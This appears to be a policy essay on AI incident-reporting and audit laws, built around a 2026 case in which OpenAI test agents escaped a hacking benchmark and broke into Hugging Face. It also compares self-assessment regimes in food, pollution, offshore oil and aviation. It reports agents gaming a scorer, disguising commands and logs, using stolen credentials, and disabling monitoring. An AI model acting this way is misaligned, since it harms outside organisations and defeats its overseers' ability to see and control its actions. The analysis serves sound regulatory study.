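The dispute returned after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July. They reportedly operated independently for days, so OpenAI could hardly claim a lack of long-range autonomy again. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* that Johnston asked where the misalignment safeguards were now.

He and other experts also thought that the models had reached the framework's Critical level for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnston acknowledged to Nolan that it was unclear whether the flaws used against Hugging Face qualified. OpenAI did not answer specific questions about whether the models had reached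 the level, and said it would publish a technical report after its review. Unclear wording had affected only the choice of safeguards in February, but in July it could have determined whether OpenAI had to stop development.

By then, however, the Preparedness Framework was no longer the document OpenAI had designated for SB 53. The replacement's chapter on risk assessment and mitigation has no counterpart to the clause the Midas Project had relied on. In that chapter, OpenAI promises to apply "appropriate" safety mitigations and not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. It also describes its tiers for loss of control as "exploratory", except those that concern AI improving itself. An outsider would find it much harder to allege a breach of these promises than of the old clause. OpenAI did not attribute the change to the complaint.

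In August, OpenAI asked California to put some of this into SB 53. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company wanted the act to require monitoring of new models during development, including training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout. OpenAI had lobbied against the act a year earlier. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, said that the costs of the new requirements could shield OpenAI from smaller competitors, but that the protections might be needed anyway.

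A statutory duty would at least stop a developer from defending itself by explaining what it meant to promise. The legislature would still have to specify how quickly a monitor must detect a problem and whether it must be able to stop the model, because the after-the-fact review that OpenAI considered inadequate in February was also a form of monitoring.

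## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the duty to report

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until 20 July, twelve days after they got onto the internet. Nobody was hurt, so the case shows whether the reporting duties in the three laws cover a loss of control that falls well short of a disaster.

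The two fullest accounts are reports of 26 August. OpenAI wrote a technical report, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) give an outside view in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, written after six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

### From a hacking test to a break-in

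OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit flaws in software. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and the models were supposed to have no way onto the internet. The test has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has solved, and some of those 198 are probably impossible.

Agents that were stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. On 8 July they started leaving each other messages on a shared internal server, and some reached the internet. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents that together posted more than 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board. About 700 of them later joined the attack.

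The agents used login credentials that people had accidentally left public, then moved deeper into Hugging Face's systems. They downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator access to part of the infrastructure. Hugging Face said the only customer content the agents reached was five datasets, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

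OpenAI says the agents were looking for answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. On either account, the agents wanted a passing score, and neither report describes an attempt to escape from OpenAI permanently.

An internal research model carried out most of the attack. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and never intended to release it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, also took part, in a version with reduced safeguards.

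The break-in was a loss of control in the EU Code's broad sense, because OpenAI could not reliably direct its agents when it did not know what they were doing. It did not meet the *International AI Safety Report*'s narrower definition, because OpenAI regained control within days of noticing. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", though the damage to Hugging Face was considerable.

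### What OpenAI noticed, and when

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. According to a Reuters report cited in Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026), OpenAI noticed the agents' hacking only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it.

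On 20 July, OpenAI staff were investigating a separate alert when they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored. They asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials and learned that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the attack. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

OpenAI had seen signs of trouble much earlier:

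| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI's report describes no response at the time |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious scanning, which staff traced to ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | After a server failed, staff found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
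| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff investigated and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The entry for 5 July is the most troubling. Staff knew the server was compromised, removed the agents' access and fixed the flaw they had found, but agents were back on the internet within three days. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at the time about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. It concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

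OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had concentrated them on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one. It says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check it.

Wijk and colleagues could not check much of the earlier history either. OpenAI set the scope of their work, which excluded the incidents during training, and almost all the transcripts they reviewed dated from 7 July or later. The public therefore has an independent account of the attack, but only OpenAI's account of most of the warnings. OpenAI could also redact non-public information. Wijk and colleagues say it withheld nothing important to their conclusions without telling readers, and they praise its openness. They also admit that, when editing,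 they considered the risk that a company might stop inviting outsiders in.

### Did OpenAI have to report it?

No court or regulator has publicly decided whether the break-in was reportable under the EU Code or SB 53, so any answer is an interpretation.

The EU Code fits the facts best. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. Counted from 20 July, OpenAI's deadline was 25 July. OpenAI could hardly argue that the breach was minor, because the agents had taken over parts of another company's production systems.

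OpenAI has a better argument about coverage because of the disputed exemption for research and testing before a model goes on the market. The involvement of GPT-5.6 Sol weakens that argument because OpenAI sells the model, though OpenAI might answer that it had configured this version only for testing. One of the model's agents ran code on a Hugging Face server, and another copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

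The five days also ended about a week before the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August, so it is unclear whether the Commission could penalise a late report from July.

**California's SB 53** is much harder to apply. Nobody died or was injured, so neither the loss of control nor any theft of model weights would count. By all public accounts, the damage to Hugging Face was far below $1 billion. Only the clause on deception could still apply, and it has three conditions.

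The first condition is that the agents used deception against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. They certainly attempted deception. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had researched how to fake or delete their own records, and had successfully disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the manipulation it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. It also says there was little evidence that the agents tried to thwart human reviewers, as opposed to the automated scorer.

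OpenAI could therefore argue that fooling a scorer is cheating on a test, not subverting a control. The attorney general could reply that the agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their answers, which is a kind of monitoring. OpenAI had apparently not built such a check, so a court would have to decide whether a model can subvert monitoring that does not exist.

Under the second condition, the exception for tests designed to elicit the behaviour probably does not apply, because ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking, not deception.

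Finally, the deception has to demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and a "critical shift" in the security landscape. An official could quote both statements against the company. But the incident is alarming because the agents were able to break into other companies, and they used most of their deception to protect a test score. A court that looked only at the deception might find that this condition was not met.

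The attorney general has a plausible case, but a cautious lawyer could also have advised OpenAI that no report was due. If a report was due, the 15-day reporting period would have ended on 4 August at the earliest. It could have ended later if OpenAI discovered the deception only while reviewing transcripts.

OpenAI disclosed a better candidate for the clause in October. It said that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press. Those agents interfered with monitoring, but they did not necessarily deceive anyone, because an agent can disable a monitor openly.

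**New York's RAISE Act** was not yet in force. If it had been, the answer would probably have been the same as in California, because the two laws list the same incidents, but OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report instead of 15 days. OpenAI might also have argued that the Act did not cover a test run outside New York. The June 2025 bill, with its wider list of incidents, would have fit the break-in better.

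### Which reports reached officials

Commissioner Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI filed an incident report in Europe, but the filing date does not appear to be public, so outsiders cannot tell whether the company met the five-day limit.

No report to California's Office of Emergency Services is publicly known, but one may have been made, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the act did not cover the break-in and that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, considers this a mistake. His view is some evidence of what the act was meant to do, but it does not bind a court.

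OpenAI deserves credit for telling the public about the incident on 21 July, one day after making the connection. A confidential report filed on the last permitted day would have given officials less information, and later. But disclosure was hard to avoid, since Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and had OpenAI's server name in its records.

Most losses of control have no such witness. According to IBTimes UK, California says in its complaint that OpenAI had publicly reported 27 losses of control by mid-November but told investigators there had been more than 80, so more than 53 were not public. Many may have been trivial, and the total does not mean that agents carried out 80 successful attacks. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the unreported ones were without at least a short description of each.

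### Australia's Medicare portal and Anthropic's three breaches

A case in Australia went unreported for longer. In June 2026, OpenAI agents got into a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. California alleges that the agents accessed non-public data on Australian government websites, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI reportedly knew of the access in August but told the Australian government only on 10 September, at least ten days later.

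SB 53 probably required no report here, because nobody was injured and no public account describes deception of OpenAI. The EU Code might have required one, if the breach was serious enough and the Act covered the agents' use, but that report would have gone to Brussels. All three laws require developers to report incidents to the authorities. None requires them to tell the organisation their agents have broken into, although the owner of a compromised system usually has the most urgent need to know. Data protection and cybersecurity laws may fill that gap in some countries.

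Anthropic's case raises the same problem of delay. On 30 July, the company disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Under the EU Code, these break-ins could also count as serious cybersecurity breaches. Under SB 53, whether they had to be reported would again depend on the deception clause. Anthropic did not necessarily miss any deadline by disclosing them three months after the first test, because the reporting periods start only when the developer finds out.

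Because both companies had cases, it is harder to blame one laboratory's carelessness alone. The EU Code's rule on near misses extends to similar models at other companies, so Anthropic would have had good reason to re-examine its assessments after 21 July, and OpenAI after 30 July.

### The investigations

State officials initially relied on what the companies and the press had told them. In early August, Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, led 15 states in ordering OpenAI to preserve everything related to the break-in, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Pennsylvania's attorney general joined them and said in a statement that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model (Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). OpenAI says it never intended to release the model. The mistake may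 be loose wording, but the legal duties that apply depend on whether a model was on the market or inside a laboratory.

Alabama's attorney general went further on 24 August and announced a subpoena over what he called a "complete lack of oversight" (Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026)). No outcome of the investigation is publicly known.

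California announced its own investigation in September (Lecher 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*) and sued OpenAI on 16 November. Attorney General Rob Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic (TheWrap, *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*), but he has sued only OpenAI.

In the complaint, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. OpenAI's timeline gives that claim considerable support. The office also alleges that the company misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. OpenAI says it has responded with detailed reports and stronger safeguards. No court has ruled on the allegations.

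California wants $2,500 in penalties from each defendant per violation. If a judge counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. The judge could count differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a violation. But the request for court-ordered changes probably matters more to OpenAI than the money.

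The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other laboratories, an official confirmed in Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The inquiry reportedly began before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. As of 5 December, neither the FTC nor the European Commission had announced a finding against OpenAI or Anthropic over these incidents.

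METR wants independent researchers to investigate the causes of such cases, including whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*). That would take weeks or months and require deep access to the developer. The state can learn of an incident from the brief report SB 53 requires, but someone would still have to investigate its cause.

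### What the laws would have caught before July

Agents had misused Hugging Face more than six weeks before the break-in. On 26 May, during separate research, they used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository there and set up a relay to the internet. The episode was small, but people had already lost the ability to keep those agents within their assigned environment. SB 53 would not have required a report, because nobody was hurt and the agents do not seem to have deceived OpenAI. The EU Code probably would not have required one either, because the breach would be hard to call serious.

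The compromised server of 5 July is harder to classify. Agents had taken administrator-level control of an important internal system, which an official could reasonably call a serious cybersecurity breach even though the victim was OpenAI. The first report would then have been due on 10 July, the day before agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI could reply that the agents had attacked a research server during a hacking test and had harmed no one outside the company.

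Under SB 53, even this takeover would have counted only if it had involved the right kind of deception.

The AI Office could hardly have prevented the attack with one day's notice. A duty to report might have done more good inside OpenAI, because someone senior would have had to explain in writing what the agents had done and why it was safe to resume the tests. OpenAI's account suggests that nobody with the necessary authority considered those facts together.

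Faster monitoring has not solved the problem. According to IBTimes UK, California's complaint describes an agent that escaped during a training run on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run continued for two more hours before staff intervened. On the public facts, neither state law would require OpenAI to report the escape, and the EU Code probably would not either.

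The two state laws thus require developers to report mainly the injuries and disasters that follow a loss of control. Their deception clause can require a report earlier, but only if the model deceives its developer and the deception reveals enough added risk. The EU Code covers more incidents, including attacks like the one on Hugging Face, though it usually requires a report after an outsider has suffered harm.

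If every misstep were reportable, a regulator could not read all the reports. OpenAI reviewed millions of model runs after the incident and found that agents often look for shortcuts, some of them harmless or even useful. But agents leave their test environment or use a stranger's credentials much less often. OpenAI counted a little over 80 losses of control, and an office with a few specialists could read that many short reports.

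## Self-assessment under law in other hazardous industries

Judging whether a company's whole safety plan is good enough takes more skill and access than reading eighty incident reports, which a small office can do. Officials who oversee meat plants, coal mines, oil platforms and aircraft have been trying to make this judgment for decades. Their record gives some idea of when legally requiring companies to assess their own products works.

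### Plans that companies write and officials enforce

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts regulation by the stage of a company's work at which the state steps in. A technology standard governs how the company acts, for instance by requiring a certain filter. A performance standard limits the result, such as how much of a chemical leaves the plant. Management-based regulation applies earlier, when the company is planning. The company must study a hazard and write a plan to control it, but it chooses the methods itself. Many such laws also require the company to carry out the plan.

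American meat and poultry processors have assessed their own hazards under rules the Department of Agriculture issued in 1996. A sausage maker, for example, lists what could go wrong at each step and picks the points where it can control the hazard, such as the oven. It sets a limit for each point, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do if the oven is too cool. A safety framework for AI has similar parts: thresholds, safeguards and a plan for incidents. But food scientists know which temperatures kill bacteria, and a sausage maker can check them with a thermometer, whereas AI developers have no equally reliable way to set or check thresholds for loss-of-control risk.

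Braithwaite (1982), in *Enforced Self-Regulation*, proposed a stricter arrangement in which the government would compel each company to write rules for its own circumstances. An agency would hear from citizens' groups, then approve the rules or send them back if they were too lax. Breaking an approved rule would be an offence. Each company would also need an independent compliance group. The group's internal reports would stay confidential so that staff could write frankly, but if managers overruled the group, its director would have to tell the agency or face prosecution.

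SB 53 contains only part of this. California can punish a developer for breaking its own rules, but no official approves those rules beforehand, and nobody has to tell the state when managers overrule the safety staff. Of Braithwaite's examples, the closest to SB 53 is a set of US rules on oil spills. Companies that handled oil wrote their own prevention plans, and the Environmental Protection Agency reviewed a plan only if a spill occurred. Departing from the plan could cost a company $5,000 a day. But a professional engineer had to certify that the plan followed good engineering practice, whereas SB 53 requires no outside certification.

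In another of his cases, the carmaker Chrysler had departed from specifications in its own approved application to sell vehicles. Chrysler argued that its cars still met the federal emission limits, but a court upheld the penalties. By the same logic, California could fine a developer for skipping a test it had promised, even if the model turned out to be harmless.

Agency approval might also have prevented the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. Braithwaite expected rules written for one company to be simpler and more precise than general ones, and so easier to enforce. OpenAI's clause on misalignment safeguards was neither simple nor precise, but an agency with the power to send it back could have asked what it meant before OpenAI relied on it. Braithwaite conceded that companies would still get provisions past the agency unnoticed, because their lawyers would study the wording more closely than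 any official.

### When self-assessment should work

The main argument for both approaches is that companies know more than the state. Braithwaite found that three inspectors from the parent company visited one Australian drug factory twice a year, unannounced, and stayed for more than a week. The government sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew when to expect the visit. But he warned that companies better able to regulate themselves are "not necessarily more willing" to do it well.

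Coglianese and Lazer add that management-based regulation is most attractive where officials can't easily measure the result, and where companies differ too much, or change too fast, for one required method to suit them all. In related work summarised in EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), Harvard researchers say this kind of regulation is also likely to be cost-effective where ordinary rules would require the agency to have a great deal of information, and where the size of the risk is uncertain.

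Loss-of-control risk fits most of this well. Nobody can measure its probability, experts disagree widely about how large it is, and developers know far more about their models than officials do. The few large developers build their models in fairly similar ways, so they probably differ only modestly, but their methods change within months.

However, these conditions show only that other kinds of rule would be worse. Coglianese and Lazer hold that a duty to plan succeeds only if the state can make bad planning, or failure to follow the plan, expensive enough. In their example, a company sees a 10% chance that studying its own processes will reveal a way to save $1 million, so it will pay up to $100,000 for the study. If there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a safety measure the regulator will force the company to buy for $2 million, the study's expected value falls to minus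 $100,000, and the company would rather not do it.

A developer that tests for misalignment is in a similar position, because a bad result may trigger costly safeguards or a delay. A law that only enforces companies' promises about how they will respond to bad results could therefore discourage them from looking for any. The EU Code deals with this better than SB 53 because it requires open-ended testing whatever the developer's framework contains.

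Whether a company follows its framework also depends on the size of the penalty. Suppose following it would delay a model, costing the company $50 million. California's maximum penalty of $1 million for a single violation would not make compliance the less expensive choice, even if the company were certain to be caught. A company with $20 billion in turnover could face an EU fine of $600 million, which would outweigh the cost of the delay if it put its chance of being fined above 1 in 12. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to the cost of a violation in both places.

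### Pollution plans, and what they achieved

A weaker law can be enough when the company gains from its own plan. Massachusetts requires plants that use large quantities of toxic chemicals to draw up a plan identifying ways to use less, and a state-authorised planner must certify it. The plant does not have to carry out the plan or show it to the public. Even so, Coglianese and Lazer cite a survey in which about 80% of plants had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. The state wanted plants to find projects that made economic sense, and plants save money when they waste fewer chemicals.

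Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, tested such planning laws on a larger scale. Fourteen states adopted them in the 1990s, and she compared plants under a planning law with plants elsewhere, using data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under a planning law had larger falls in toxic chemical releases and were more likely to cut pollution at its source. She compared changes over the same years, so a national trend would not explain the result. States that pass such laws may differ from others in ways that also reduce pollution, but the study is still good evidence that a duty to plan can change what companies do.

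The benefit could shrink as plants use up the easiest improvements. It is also hard to measure because the data come from the plants' own reports. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a study of pollution-prevention plans, notes that closer monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on how well regulators can verify the reports.

The Harvard researchers found that up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts might come from reporting thresholds. A plant that falls below the threshold disappears from the data even if it still releases chemicals. Counts of AI incidents could mislead in the same way, because a company that classifies fewer events as reportable will appear to be getting safer.

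Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, reviewed four empirical studies and concluded that these strategies can help but are unlikely to be reliable enough to be the main means of environmental protection. They also describe research on pulp and paper mills in four countries, where managers ranged from "true believers", who did more than the law required, to laggards, who resisted even their basic duties. If a law lets each company write its own plan, companies with managers like the laggards will do the least.

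American factories also had to obey ordinary emissions limits, so the public had some protection even if a factory's plan was poor. The state AI laws don't back up a developer's framework with any such limit.

### Food inspectors who could not judge the plans

In the first years of the food rules, officials could enforce a company's plan but not evaluate it. The Food and Drug Administration could visit each fish processor only once a year and look at a single product line. In about half of the visits that line wasn't running, so the inspector could check only the paperwork. Coglianese and Lazer report that most fish processors still had plans that did not comply three years after the rules took effect.

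The Department of Agriculture had far more people and kept inspectors in every meat and poultry plant. But those inspectors had been hired to examine carcasses by sight and smell, and few were experts in microbes, so they could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was good. Officials in the two largest inspection offices thought they would need up to five more years to review all the plans.

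California's attorney general would be in much the same position as the meat inspectors. His office could confirm that a developer ran 200 sabotage tests as promised, if it had the right records. But it would need people who could design better tests before it could object that these were too easy. The EU's AI Office can at least run its own evaluations, and New York's office can get help from university researchers.

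### Offshore platforms after Piper Alpha

Britain requires offshore oil and gas operators to assess their own risks, but the regulator can refuse to accept the assessment. On 6 July 1988, explosions and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil and gas platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended in 1990 that each operator prepare a safety case for its own installation instead of mainly following detailed rules. Regulations made this a requirement in 1992. An operator must identify what could cause a major accident and show how it controls the risk, and it may not run the installation until the Health and Safety Executive, the national safety regulator, has accepted the case.

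The Health and Safety Executive, not the operator, sets the outer limit of acceptable risk. It treats a yearly chance of death of about 1 in 1,000 as the most any worker should face, and below that level the operator must still reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Operators also report leaks of oil and gas, which gives officials a regular count of events that could have become disasters.

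It is hard to tell how much the safety cases have helped. No platform disaster on that scale has happened in British waters since, but such disasters were rare before 1988 as well. The whole industry came under the new rules within a few years, so nobody can compare platforms with and without safety cases the way Bennear compared factories. Britain also moved offshore safety regulation away from the government department that promoted oil production, which may have mattered as much as the safety cases did.

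### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation regulators have decades of accident records and a numerical safety target, both of which AI regulators lack. They expect a manufacturer to show that a failure likely to destroy an airliner will occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Braithwaite used civil aviation as an early model for his proposal because airlines wrote the procedures for each new route and a national authority approved them. But he attributed the 1979 crash of an Air New Zealand plane in Antarctica, with 257 people aboard, partly to officials who had not examined an unusual route closely enough.

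Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX failed in another way. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated much of the work to Boeing's own employees, who acted on the agency's behalf. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS relied on a faulty reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

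A panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had received information about the MCAS software in fragments, and that nobody had evaluated the software as a complete function. In 2020, the majority staff of the transportation committee in the US House of Representatives reported that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the outcome catastrophic. The usual assumption was that pilots would respond within 4 seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to represent the FAA knew about this result, but the FAA did not receive it.

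Boeing's staff had the knowledge that self-assessment is supposed to draw on, but the bad result did not reach an official who could act on it. OpenAI had a similar internal problem before the Hugging Face break-in, when staff saw agents getting onto the internet but the leaders responsible for incidents did not understand what was happening. Delegation does not always end this way, since the FAA relied on it for decades while flying became very safe. But the FAA missed this fault even though it had agreed-upon failure rates to work with and the power to withhold a certificate. Two similar crashes in five months then made the fault obvious, and regulators grounded the plane. A misaligned model might do harm for much longer before anyone recognised a pattern.

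### Applying the conditions to loss of control

In most of these industries, officials could measure something short of a catastrophe, such as pounds of chemicals, bacteria in meat or gas leaks on a platform. The Department of Agriculture supplemented meat plants' own safety plans with tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. For loss of control, the nearest equivalent would be a count of escapes, disabled monitors and other near misses. Such a count could show that a company's safeguards were failing more often than its framework assumed, though it would not measure the probability of a catastrophe. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover most of these events.

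AI regulators have the clear advantage of supervising few companies. The US rule on chemical accidents at work covered more than 25,000 facilities, while the EU Code's drafters expected its strictest duties to apply to 5 to 15 developers. Coglianese and Lazer consider advance approval too expensive where there are many sites. They also think early involvement by regulators may be worthwhile if it is unclear what makes a plan acceptable, or if companies might treat planning as a formality. On their reasoning, a developer's framework for loss of control is a strong candidate for advance approval, which none of the three laws requires.

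Coglianese has since applied the theory to AI. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) argue that fixed barriers are unrealistic for AI and that management-based regulation, which they compare to a leash, would work better. One of their reasons, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *The Future of AI Regulation* (2025), is that AI is too varied for prescriptive rules. This is convincing for AI as a whole, which ranges from medical software to chatbots. It is less convincing for a dozen companies that train similar models, where the speed of change is the better argument for flexibility.

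Coglianese and Crum add that management-based regulation, in which companies write their own safety plans, protects other people only if someone supervises the companies closely. The "trust but verify" defence of SB 53 also depends on close supervision. California's supervision is weak at present, because its officials can sue a developer but cannot inspect its models or reject its framework.

The strongest reason to leave testing methods open, as the EU Code mostly does, is that a bad test written into law could be hard to remove. It could also discourage work on better tests, much as Coglianese and Lazer warn that requiring a technology can remove a company's incentive to find a better one.

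Approved plans can become outdated too. With a five-year backlog, a meat plant that improved its plan might wait years for a review of the new version. Braithwaite found that about 90% of the dust-control plans in American coal mines had become little more than agency questionnaires that the companies filled in. An office that approved AI frameworks would therefore have to reconsider them within weeks and keep checking whether a standard answer still fitted the newest model.

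Companies can choose their own methods and still face a fixed limit on risk. Braithwaite would have let mining companies write many of their own rules, but he wanted one national limit on coal dust that no company could negotiate, and he thought a mine that could not meet it should close. A dust limit works because inspectors can measure dust, but they could not check a numerical limit on the risk of losing control of an AI model the same way.

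A regulator with the power to refuse a plan could still act without its own measure of the risk. It could require the developer to supply evidence and withhold approval if the evidence was poor, as Britain's regulator can with an oil platform. The developer would then bear the burden of the uncertainty, which today falls largely on the public. But the regulator would need staff able to recognise a weak safety argument, and it would have to be willing to delay a valuable product when the argument was weak.

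## Illinois audits and California's proposals for outside judges

No US state can yet reject a developer's safety framework, but from 2028 Illinois will require large developers to hire an outsider to check how well they follow their own frameworks. Governor JB Pritzker signed Senate Bill 315 (SB 315) on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, according to National Law Review. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws in September on who may do this kind of work. In November, after AI agents had escaped over the summer, he proposed requiring outside testing and giving the state the power to shut models down.

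SB 315, formally the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, takes most of its wording from California's SB 53, including the definition of catastrophic risk, the four kinds of critical safety incident and the ten matters a framework must describe. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, as in New York. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common state model emerging from the three laws, with the audit as one of the main Illinois additions.

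### What the Illinois auditor checks

Under section 10(d), a large developer must have an independent party audit its "compliance with the requirements of this Section" every year. Section 10 requires the developer to publish a framework and follow it, report on each new model, send the state summaries of risks from internal use, and not mislead people about catastrophic risk. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviation. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority.

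Section 10(d) does not require the auditor to assess whether the company's thresholds are strict enough, whether its tests can detect the danger or whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Even the auditor's recommendations cover only how the company could better ensure compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, also describes an audit of compliance and internal controls.

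For loss of control, this means a company can pass an audit with a very weak threshold. Under xAI's August 2025 criterion, for example, a model could lie in 49% of cases on an honesty test and an auditor could still report full compliance. A vague threshold is even easier to pass. If a framework applied only to models with a "moderate capacity" for sabotage, a phrase from Anthropic's voluntary policy, the auditor could hardly call the company's own reading of "moderate" a deviation.

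A bold auditor could go somewhat further, because the audited section includes the ban on false statements. If a company has written that its risk of losing control is low, the auditor has to consider whether that is misleading. An auditor who found that the company's only evidence was a test its model had recognised as a test could report that. The company would answer that it had made the statement reasonably and in good faith, which SB 315 accepts as a defence.

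Section 17 also gives some support to a broader reading of the audit requirement. It lets developers follow equivalent federal rules instead, provided those rules require audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks and critical safety incident reporting" that are at least as strict as the Illinois ones. Legislators apparently thought the Illinois audit covered the assessment. But the quoted phrase doesn't match the audit clause well, because it includes incident reporting, which is a duty under section 15, and the auditor doesn't have to check compliance with that section. A court would probably follow the clause that sets out the auditor's task.

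The check on internal controls may do the most good. An auditor who asked how OpenAI passes on warnings internally might have found out why some early signs of the Hugging Face break-in did not reach the leaders responsible for incident response. The auditor would not have needed a theory of misalignment to do this. But an annual audit might have come too late. OpenAI released at least three leading models in 2026, so one audit could cover several models that customers were already using.

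The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to report favorably. The auditor can see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted documents, though the developer may require that the materials stay on its premises and may restrict note-taking. SB 315 does not expressly entitle the auditor to run tests on a model.

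Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, which also goes to state officials. A bad report does not stop a release, but it gives the attorney general a signed account of what went wrong. In California, that information has so far had to come from watchdogs, the press or subpoenas. The penalty for breaking the framework or skipping the audit is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

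### California's verifiers and its register of auditors

California's SB 813 provides for "independent verification organisations". In the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these are auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing the risks of AI systems and in choosing methods for doing so. Their job is broader than the Illinois auditor's, because they could find a model dangerous even if the company had followed its framework perfectly.

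California's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish the criteria for recognising verifiers. It must consider their expertise, conflicts of interest and independence, and consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. But each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. An earlier version of the legislation, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed, would have created a state commission on AI standards and safety and let auditors assess models against an "advanced safety standard".

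Letting verifiers use different methods makes some sense while the science is unsettled, since a second kind of test may reveal what the first one missed. It also lets a developer choose the verifier whose methods suit it best. The developer may pay the verifier at market rates, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the arrangement a "voluntary flexible framework". No developer has to hire a verifier, so a company that expects a bad result can avoid being assessed.

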